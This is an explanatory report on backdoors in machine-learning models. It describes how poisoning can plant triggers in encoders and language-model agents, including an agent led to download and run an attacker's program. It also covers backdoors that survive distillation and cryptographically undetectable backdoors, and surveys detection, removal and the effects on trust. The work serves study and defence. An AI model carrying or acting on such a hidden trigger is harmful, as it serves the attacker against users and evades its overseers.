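In 2021, Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong introduced one called BadEncoder. An encoder is a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, much as a face-recognition system turns a face into a template. A developer can download an encoder and train only a small classifier to interpret the numbers. Write *g* for the encoder and *h* for the small classifier, so that the label for picture *x* is *h(g(x))*. The attacker picks a reference picture *r*, for example of a stop sign, and trains the encoder so that

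*g(T(x)) ≈ g(r)*

for any picture *x* with the trigger added. The developer, who knows nothing about this, trains *h* to label stop signs correctly. It then follows that

*h(g(T(x))) ≈ h(g(r)) = "stop sign"*

so the new classifier gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present, even though the developer's own data were clean. The attacker does have to guess what the encoder will be used for, because the reference picture must belong to a class that the developer's classifier recognises.

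*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of a language model's training survives the later stages, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

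The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's computers. The table shows how often the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | File path with the company's name | Unusual characters |
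|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single try is lower. An agent that ran the command 8% of the time on every request would do so at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time, since

*1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93*

Counting 32 tries is reasonable for an agent that may encounter the same file path many times a day, but it makes these figures hard to compare with the success rates of other backdoors. Clean training did little to remove the backdoor from the largest model, where the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but all three models are small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in today's largest models.

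### Backdoors that survive distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studies a form in which the student copies the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, rather than only the text the teacher writes. The user chooses the questions, which contain no poison.

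Most existing backdoors don't survive distillation. De Muri and colleagues distilled six teacher models that had been backdoored to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate ranged from 10% to 93% in the teachers but was always below 6% in the students, hardly more than without the trigger. The triggers were rare words that almost never appeared in the users' questions, so the students had almost no examples of the backdoor to learn from.

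They then designed a trigger from three common words that seldom appear together. When a question contains just one of these words, the teacher still answers normally, but the word slightly raises the probability of the hidden behaviour. The student copies that small change over thousands of questions and learns to associate all three words with the behaviour. The backdoor transferred more strongly as the share of questions containing at least one of the words increased, which supports this explanation.

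The table shows results for students of three teachers. The hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests in one test and answering in French in the other.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without | French answers, with trigger | French answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
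| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French results are the clearest evidence that the students inherited the backdoor, since they almost never switched language without the trigger. The harmful answers are harder to interpret. The Mistral student gave them equally often with and without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general but had not inherited a working backdoor. The Qwen student also gave many harmful answers without the trigger, which its developer would probably notice.

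The attacker has to choose trigger words that are common in the student's training questions, so they must guess which questions the developer will use. In tests with Llama 3 models, a trigger designed for one public set of questions produced harmful answers 24% of the time in a student trained on that set, and 8% to 9% in students trained on two other sets. When the attacker designed the trigger for all three sets, the rate reached 60% in one student.

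These students were language models. De Muri and colleagues also cite earlier attacks in which backdoors in image and text classifiers survived distillation, though several of these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the student's training data.

A company that finds a backdoor in a teacher model therefore also has to test the student models trained from it, and any models that other teams have built from those students. It can do this only if it has kept a list of which model came from which. If a student has the backdoor, its stored outputs are also suspect.

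## Why backdoors go unnoticed and are hard to remove

The longer a backdoor stays active, the more harm it can do. If an attacker submits *r* triggered inputs a year for *T* years, the expected loss *k · s · c∗* becomes

*r · T · s · c∗*

The insurer in the earlier example loses about $180,000 and accumulates another million suspect records each year the backdoor goes unnoticed. Finding it after three years instead of one costs the insurer an extra $360,000 and leaves two million more records in doubt.

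A backdoored model can go through five stages: an acceptance test, normal operation, suspicion, confirmation and repair. The attacker can use the trigger from the first day of operation until the repair is finished, so a delay at any later stage adds to *T*.

### The acceptance test

A buyer usually tests a classifier on a sample of ordinary inputs. If each input has a probability *p* of containing the trigger by chance, the probability that *n* independent test inputs all miss it is

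*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If each test input has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, there is about a 99% chance that none of 10,000 test inputs will contain it. The buyer would need to test about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Even then, the error it caused would be hidden among the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

One in a million also overstates the buyer's chance of hitting the trigger, because the attacker can choose a much rarer one. Eight random lower-case letters match a given eight-letter trigger about once in 209 billion tries. Testers can improve their chances by trying likely triggers, such as stickers and glasses, but they still have to guess what the attacker chose.

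### From operation to suspicion

A classifier in use receives far more inputs than any tester could supply. If the insurer processes a million photographs each year and *p* is one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one innocent customer will set off the backdoor in that time. But nobody checks the labels, so the mistake goes into the customer's file.

People usually need a second source of information to suspect a backdoor, such as an assessor who visits the house. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) describe analysts who notice that a classifier keeps labelling variants of known malware as safe. An attacker who seldom uses the trigger gives analysts fewer chances to notice.

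A repeated error doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found it hard to tell a backdoored model from a badly trained one that consistently mislabels a certain kind of input, and natural trojans make this harder. TrojAI therefore focused on two ways of examining the model itself.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model on any input. It usually has four steps:

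1. Collect many similar models, some clean and some backdoored.
2. Summarise each model's weights with statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart by these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and have the second classifier estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

A simpler method from the University of California San Diego looks only at the final layer, which has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger works on every input, the target label's row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so large positive weights build up in it. The researchers add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

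*Q = gap / range*

The gap is the highest sum minus the next highest, and the range is the highest sum minus the lowest. Suppose nine labels have sums from 1.0 to 1.4 and the tenth has a sum of 3.0. Then *Q* = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8, which suggests that the tenth label is the target of a backdoor.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's program took about ten minutes to check all the models in a TrojAI malware round. The method works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread the backdoor over many small changes. It also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, so an organisation that gets a score of 80% still doesn't know what the trigger is or which records to check.

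### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For images, a typical search goes as follows:

1. Pick a label *t* that the attacker might have chosen.
2. Add an arbitrary pattern to a set of clean pictures.
3. Calculate how changing each pixel of the pattern would affect the model's score for *t*, and adjust the pattern to raise that score.
4. Repeat until most of the pictures receive label *t*, while keeping the pattern as small as possible.
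5. Do the same for every other label, and look for one that needs an unusually small pattern.

In the earlier notation, the search looks for the trigger function *T* that minimises

*L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · size(T)*

averaged over the clean pictures. The first term is small when the model gives label *t*, and *λ* sets the penalty for a large pattern.

Searching every label in full is slow. K-Arm, a method that spends more time on labels whose patterns are shrinking quickly, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. In one model, the pattern for the true target was larger than many of the others until the fifth round of the search, so a scan that stopped sooner could have missed the backdoor.

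Text needs a different approach because a program can't change a word gradually. Some scanners therefore replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. They then adjust the weights and identify the words that end up with the highest weights.

For large language models, a method called BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts, each followed by a possible first word of that output. If the word is right, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of the output, even without the trigger.

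A reconstructed trigger is stronger evidence than an estimated probability that a classifier has a backdoor, because investigators can test the trigger on new inputs and search old ones for it. But reconstruction methods assume that the trigger is small and consistent, and one TrojAI team developed a way to train backdoors that these methods fail to find.

### The TrojAI blind tests

TrojAI's organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. They published some, labelled to show which had backdoors, and kept the rest on isolated computers. Teams submitted finished detectors, which ran on the hidden models without internet access or help from the team. Later rounds gave teams fewer published models to learn from, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored one.

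The table shows AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The weight-analysis scores come from one team, while the trigger-inversion scores are the best that Reese and colleagues list under that heading.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Traffic from hijacked computers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
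| Object detection (2023 round) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Image classification (five rounds) | – | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text sentiment (two rounds) | – | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models was measured on only 12 models, all adapted from existing ones. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

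Testing on a set where half the models have backdoors also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then among 100,000 models it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990. Fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real, so each one needs further investigation.

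Detectors often did poorly outside the round they were built for. The organisers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the other two, although all three involved the same basic task. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round. Adapting detectors from images to language took much more work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

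One exception was a detector for game-playing agents, which scored an AUC of 0.98 in a new set of game environments without any adjustment. An organisation can't assume its scanner will transfer this well, so it needs to test the scanner on models like its own before relying on a clean result.

TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

*fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀*

*A₀* and *A₁* are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *C₀* and *C₁* are the clean accuracies. If the repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For language models, the score on a general knowledge test replaces clean accuracy.

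The best fidelity in the language-model round was about 0.52. Even that may overstate how well the repair worked, because the score counts a model that never had a backdoor as fully repaired. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody has solved complete removal, and that a repair can reduce the threat but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

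In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing in advance what the trigger is or what the backdoor does. It relies on three signs that the company's researchers found in backdoored models.

When a prompt contains a trigger, the model focuses on the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its output becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem can have many possible answers, but the trigger shifts nearly all the probability to the attacker's answer.

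The second sign is that backdoored models tend to reveal their poisoned training data. When the researchers prompted models with the special markers used to format chats, the models produced fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The third sign is that an incomplete or misspelt trigger often also activates the backdoor. In some models, one token of the original phrase was enough.

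The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. Microsoft tested it on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective and had few false positives, but the announcement gives no detection or false-positive rates.

The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only query the model can't use it. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and is less reliable when a backdoor makes the model write many different pieces of insecure code. It would also be hard to apply to an ordinary image or malware classifier, which outputs only labels and so can't reproduce its training data.

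### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Even better scanners may not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They compare a model *h* from honest training with a backdoored model *h̃*. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

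*|Pr[D(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"]|*

is negligible. In other words, any test that runs in a realistic time flags clean models practically as often as backdoored ones. What the test can do depends on whether the inspector can only query the model or can also see its weights.

The result holds for any model if the inspector has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the answers but do nothing else. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

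Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a dishonest supplier who trains a loan classifier for a bank. The supplier adds a program that checks for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The program treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the classifier and approves the loan. The supplier can then sell applicants the small changes they need to get approved.

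The bank's tests fail for the same reason as the acceptance test, but *p* is now far smaller. If a random string has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being a valid signature, a bank making a billion queries a second for a century would have only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding one. Seeing other people's triggered applications wouldn't help the bank make a new one.

An inspector who can see the weights might notice the signature checker, because this method does not hide it. The inspector could then reject the model, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

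**Full access to the weights.** Here the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. One of them computes

*h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )*

where honest training draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key *κ*, every product *gᵢ · κ* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *κ* to an input shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The whole sum then changes sign, and so does the label.

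The attacker can use the correct training program and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. Even an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar construction for another one-layer network assumes instead that finding a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard. These backdoors are easier to copy, however, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *κ*.

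Most modern classifiers have many layers, and training adjusts all their weights, so this second proof doesn't cover them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks, but using a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

Many backdoors planted by poisoning don't have this protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attacks in which information about the trigger enters training only through the labels. If a model can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. The defender still has to get those examples, which is hard without knowing the trigger. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover clean-label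 attacks like those on malware classifiers, where the attacker designs the poisoned files.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their approach avoids relying on the model's answer to the input an attacker has chosen. Suppose a model should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last two digits, but an attacker has corrupted its answer for 12. For any number *r*, a correct model satisfies

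*f(12) = f(12 + r) − f(r)*

if all the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. With *r* = 30, the model gives *f(42)* = 94 and *f(30)* = 10, and the difference is 84, the correct answer for 12. The user repeats this with new random values of *r* and takes the most common result. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the chance that most of 11 results are wrong is below one in ten million.

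This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that links different inputs. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. Nobody has a comparable rule for identifying faces or harmful files, so the method doesn't yet protect the classifiers in most of the earlier experiments.

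A more widely applicable defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The 2024 paper points out that a dishonest trainer can also corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that the average is wrong.

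### Backdoors added at compilation

Inspecting the data and the trained weights won't reveal a backdoor added after training. *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022) describes ImpNet, an attack by Eleanor Clifford, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. A tampered compiler detects what kind of model it is translating and adds a suitable backdoor to the finished program. The original model has no backdoor, so analysing its weights or running trigger inversion on it would find nothing.

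Clifford and colleagues argue that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. If a compiler inserts the backdoor, the compiled program will give the same answers as the original model on ordinary inputs, so a buyer who compares the two on those inputs won't find it. An organisation therefore also needs to know where its compiler came from. If it retrains the model and uses the same compiler, the backdoor will return.

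### Filtering inputs

The quickest repair is to block or clean suspicious inputs without changing the model. If investigators know that the trigger is a sticker, they can reject every photograph that contains it. This takes little effort, but a similar object may also activate the backdoor.

Filters for unknown triggers need more preparation. In TrojAI's image-repair round, one program compared each picture's effect inside the model with the effects of 300 reference pictures, and corrected the unusual ones. It cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% on backdoored models. Removing suspicious weights left the attack success rate at 24% and clean accuracy at 71%.

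The filter was trained on 288 road-sign models, half of them backdoored, with examples of the triggers. Few organisations would have such a collection. In another test, using reference pictures from a different source raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%. The filter also leaves the backdoor in the model, so the backdoor becomes active again if someone copies the model without the filter.

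### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on trusted data changes the model itself and takes less computation than training a new one. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on backdoored malware classifiers, using clean data equal to 10% of the training set. They tried it against two backdoors, one by Severi and colleagues for Windows files and one by Yang and colleagues that protects a single family of Android malware.

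PBP, a method for removing backdoors, first trains a new network on clean data while making its internal activity resemble that of the backdoored model. It marks as suspect the weights that this training pushes hardest to change. PBP then adds random noise to the backdoored model and fine-tunes it, periodically reversing the updates to the suspect weights so that the model unlearns what they do.

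| Data and share poisoned | Attack success, original | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, PBP | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Windows, 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

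Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected either backdoor. PBP weakened both, but an attacker with a 15% success rate can still get malware through by sending a few dozen different files. The paper's abstract describes a reduction to "almost 0%", but only the best Android result was that low.

Even a small loss of clean accuracy could be expensive. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to harmless files that the repaired model labels as malware. Half of the Windows test files were harmless, so if overall accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, the share of harmless files that set off an alarm rose by nearly 5 points. At that rate, a company that scans a million harmless files would get almost 50,000 extra false alarms. For the Android models, further training recovered between 0.7 and 1.4 points of clean accuracy, though in one case the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.7%.

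An attacker can also stop fine-tuning from removing a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect.

### Retraining from trusted data

Training a new model from scratch avoids inheriting anything from the old weights, but the organisation needs enough trusted data to do it. This is a problem for a security company that buys millions of files from a public platform. The organisation also has to trust the training software, the compiler and the source of random numbers.

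A trigger may still work after a model is retrained on clean data. In the Windows experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that a model trained without any poisoned files still labelled up to about 90% of triggered malware as benign. The attacker had built the trigger from features that the classifier already associated with harmless software, so it worked much like a natural trojan. An organisation that knows the old trigger should therefore test the retrained model with it.

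### Withdrawal

Of these measures, only withdrawing the classifier reliably stops new false labels, but the organisation then has to do the classifier's work some other way. If the insurer's staff spent five minutes on each of about 2,740 photographs a day, at $30 an hour, the work would cost about $6,850 a day. The backdoor was costing about $490 a day in false payments, so withdrawal seems to cost more than it saves if that rate continues.

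It may not continue, because an attacker who learns of the investigation might submit as many triggered claims as possible before the repair. The insurer could instead keep the classifier for sorting claims but stop it from approving payments. Staff would then check only the claims labelled "storm damage", a tenth of the total, at a cost of about $685 a day. For a lock on a laboratory or a filter protecting a hospital's network, a single successful attack could do damage far greater than the expense of a few weeks of manual checks, so withdrawing the classifier is easier to justify.

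## How discovery damages trust in an organisation

Once an organisation discovers a backdoor in its classifier, people have to decide how far to keep trusting the organisation. Suppose a newspaper reports that an insurer's classifier labelled any photograph containing a certain sticker as "storm damage", and that nobody at the company noticed for a year. Customers and partners may doubt the insurer. Its claims staff may doubt the classifier's other labels, and the insurer may doubt the classifier's supplier.

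No published study seems to have measured how any of these groups reacts to a backdoor. The closest evidence comes from experiments on accusations, algorithm errors and misleading AI explanations, and from share prices after security breaches.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. Whether that person or organisation deserves trust depends on three qualities:

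- **Ability:** competence in the relevant area
- **Benevolence:** wanting to do good to whoever trusts them
- **Integrity:** keeping to principles that whoever trusts them finds acceptable

Integrity in this sense is close to honesty, and has nothing to do with whether anyone has altered data.

Ordinary misclassification mainly raises doubts about an organisation's ability. If an insurer's classifier mistakes worn tiles for storm damage in poor light, customers may conclude that the insurer bought a weak model. A backdoor raises the same doubts, because the insurer failed to find it, but customers may also ask whether the insurer cared enough to check its supplier, whether it kept quiet after finding out, and whether an employee was involved. The insurer is a victim of the attack and may have been honest throughout, but outsiders can't easily tell.

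*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that shows how much this difference can matter. Business students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant whose former employer had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. In one version she hadn't known the tax rules, and in the other she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised or denied the accusation. The table shows how likely participants were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two rows come from a pilot with 71 students and the others from the main experiment with 200.

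| When participants gave the rating | Accused of not knowing the rules | Accused of acting deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 5.28 | 4.84 |
| Just after the accusation | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| After an apology | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| After a denial | 4.22 | 4.45 |

The accusation alone caused most of the loss of trust, although nobody had offered any proof. An apology restored trust slightly better than a denial when the accusation was of a lack of knowledge, but much worse when it was of a deliberate act. Kim and colleagues argue that people see one poor performance as a lapse that any competent person might have, but one dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest character, which an apology then confirms.

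The tax return was the same in both versions, so the participants' reactions depended on how they interpreted the mistake. People can also interpret a backdoor in different ways, such as careless purchasing or an inside job. If the insurer had known about the backdoor for months and hidden it, hiding it would be a separate dishonest act.

### Customers and partners

When the backdoor is discovered, customers learn that an outsider was able to decide some of the insurer's claims. Those whose claims the insurer refused may demand a review, and others may leave. A partner that uses the insurer's claims records, such as a bank, learns that some of them may be false and might stop accepting them until someone has checked them.

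Customers may be more forgiving when they blame an algorithm than when they blame a person. In one experiment in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), people read about a fictional investment firm that had lost its customers' money. On average, they rated the firm 4.55 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a manager had, where a higher score is more favourable. In another experiment, participants could donate some of their $1.50 payment to charity through a company that had published an offensive advertisement. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. Srinivasan and Abi argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they think it has less capacity to intend and act.

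The insurer probably can't count on this leniency. When 310 people read that Twitter had shown users offensive posts by mistake, their opinion of the company depended on what had chosen the posts:

| What chose the posts | Average opinion of Twitter |
|---|---|
| An algorithm | 4.76 |
| A machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 |
| Employees | 4.20 |

Participants judged the company as harshly for mistakes made by a machine-learning algorithm, described to them as one that learns from past data, as for mistakes made by its employees. Backdoored classifiers also learn from data, but attackers plant backdoors on purpose, whereas the failures in these experiments were all mistakes. Customers who learn of an attack may blame the attacker instead of the insurer, or may blame the insurer for letting the attacker in. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

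### Share prices after security breaches

Companies often fear lasting damage to their reputation after a security breach. Researchers test for this with event studies, which compare a company's share price after the news with what the wider market would predict:

*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

If a share falls by 2% on a day when the market's movement would predict a fall of 0.5%, its abnormal return is −1.5%.

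Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied how share prices changed after newspapers reported breaches at US companies. They found only limited evidence that prices fell overall. Prices fell clearly after breaches involving unauthorised access to confidential data, but showed no significant change after other breaches.

Later research mostly found that security incidents reduce share prices, but Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues question that consensus in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. They examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. This was statistically significant by the usual method, but not after they corrected for two problems. Share prices vary more than usual around an incident, and the companies that suffer incidents tend to be similar, so their shares move together.

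The second problem can make a large difference. Suppose a typical share moves by 2.6% over three days for unrelated reasons. With 100 independent companies, the uncertainty in the average is

*2.6% / √100 = 0.26%*

A fall of 0.89% is more than three times that, which would be strong evidence of a real effect. But if each pair of companies has a correlation of just 0.05, the uncertainty rises to

*2.6% × √((1 + 99 × 0.05) / 100) ≈ 0.63%*

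The same fall is now only 1.4 times the uncertainty and could easily be chance.

Data breaches reduced share prices by an average of 1.3%, or about $1.9 billion per company, and incidents at health companies reduced them by 5.2%. Ransomware had no significant effect. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) similarly found larger falls at companies that society expects to protect people's privacy.

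The evidence on how long the damage lasts is mixed. Maréchal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tosun in which the fall in share prices was significant only on the day after the announcement. They also describe a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that shares did 3.5% worse over the following year, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, separate reputational penalties from the direct costs of a breach. On average, they found no reputational penalty for companies that lost customers' information, but a significant one for those that lost employees' information. Lasting reputational damage therefore seems possible, especially where confidentiality matters most, but it isn't the usual result of a breach.

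### From data breaches to backdoors

A company that finds a backdoor in its classifier may be unable to say which decisions were false, or whether the attacker ever used the trigger. After a data breach, by contrast, a company can often work out which files the thief copied and tell the people affected. The uncertainty about a backdoor also makes it hard for investors to estimate the financial harm when many records are suspect.

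The harm from a backdoor may also differ in kind from that of a data breach. If the backdoor let an intruder read confidential files, the findings on data breaches are a reasonable guide. If it only caused false insurance payments, it resembles the incidents that had no clear effect in the study by Campbell and colleagues. However, that study covered the early years of the internet, when few companies let software make such decisions.

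Share prices are also an indirect measure of trust, because they reflect expected fines and repair bills as well as lost customers. A company whose customers have nowhere else to go can lose their trust without losing much money. Many hospitals and government agencies have no shares, so trust in them can't be measured this way.

City governments do borrow from investors, though, so their borrowing costs are another measure. Maréchal and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 with different results. In one, news coverage of cyberattacks made borrowing more expensive. In the other, costs didn't change within 30 days of an attack, then gradually fell over two years as cities spent more on IT. The researchers attributed the fall to better security.

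### Staff who rely on the model

When the backdoor is discovered, claims staff learn that they had been accepting false labels without noticing. They may start to recheck everything, ignore the classifier, or carry on as before because they have no time to do anything else.

An experiment in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) suggests why staff might miss false outputs. The 205 participants each saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were correct, and 30 were wrong but had persuasive explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

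| Main reason for the rating | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones, and the explanation was the main reason for about 65% of ratings. Those who relied on their own knowledge did better, but they still gave wrong answers middling trust ratings. An experienced claims assessor might therefore catch some false labels that a new recruit would accept. Fan and colleagues didn't study backdoors or what happens when people discover an attack, and many classifiers give a label with no explanation.

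They also found that trust gradually fell when participants repeatedly spotted wrong answers, and recovered after a run of correct ones. That is sensible for ordinary errors, because a run of correct answers is evidence that the model is accurate. It is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. By Bayes' rule,

*new odds of a backdoor = old odds × Pr[correct run | backdoor] / Pr[correct run | no backdoor]*

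A backdoored classifier is about as accurate as a clean one when the trigger is absent, so correct labels on inputs without the trigger hardly change the odds that a repaired classifier still has a backdoor. If staff think there is a 30% chance that it does, they should still think so after a month of such labels. In practice, they will probably have started to trust it again.

### The organisation's trust in its supplier

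The insurer learns that a model it bought contained a hidden rule, but may not learn who put it there. The supplier may have planted it, or one of its employees may have acted alone. The supplier may also have unknowingly used poisoned data or a tampered pretrained model, or someone at the insurer may have altered the model after delivery. Only some of these explanations call the supplier's honesty into question, though others may raise doubts about its ability.

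Suppose one supplier in 1,000 is dishonest and always plants a backdoor, while an honest supplier unknowingly delivers a backdoored model twice in every 1,000 sales. After finding a backdoor, the insurer should put the probability that its supplier is dishonest at

*0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002) ≈ 33%*

The probability that the supplier is dishonest has risen from 0.1% to 33%, which justifies a sharp fall in trust. But the supplier is still twice as likely to be honest.

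The insurer may nevertheless treat the supplier as guilty. In Kim and colleagues' study, an unproven accusation of dishonesty made participants far less willing to give someone a one-year contract, a decision somewhat like renewing a supplier's contract. However, a supplier with a long record might get more benefit of the doubt than a job applicant.

The insurer can ask for the supplier's training records, test other models from the same source and suspend automatic payments while it investigates, or it can change suppliers.

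### How far trust should fall

Discovering a backdoor justifies a loss of trust in an organisation only to the extent that it is evidence of greater risk. How much loss is justified depends on what someone is trusting the organisation to do.

In the earlier example, the backdoor made 200 of the insurer's 1,000,000 labels false. A randomly chosen customer's label therefore had a 0.02% chance of being affected, compared with a 1% chance of an ordinary mistake. The backdoor could only produce the label "storm damage", so it didn't directly cause the insurer to refuse anyone's claim. Customers would be overreacting if they assumed that the insurer got their own claims wrong, but they have good reason to doubt that it checks its suppliers properly, because the discovery is direct evidence that it doesn't.

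Staff can also overreact by ignoring a classifier that is still more accurate than they are. Srinivasan and Abi cite earlier research in which people preferred human judgement to an imperfect algorithm even when this led to worse results. Suppose claims staff mislabel 3% of photographs without the classifier, which mislabels 1%. If they ignored it, they would make 20,000 extra mistakes a year to avoid the 200 caused by the backdoor. The 200 may still be worth avoiding, since an attacker chose them for their value and could submit more. But if staff checked only the claims labelled "storm damage", they would catch those 200 and make far fewer new mistakes.

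People would be justified in losing much more trust in a lock on a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, where even a small chance of an intruder might be unacceptable.

Trust can also fall less than the incident warrants. A steady share price may only mean that investors expect the incident to cost the organisation little, and customers may stay because they never heard about it.

### Rebuilding trust when no test can clear the model

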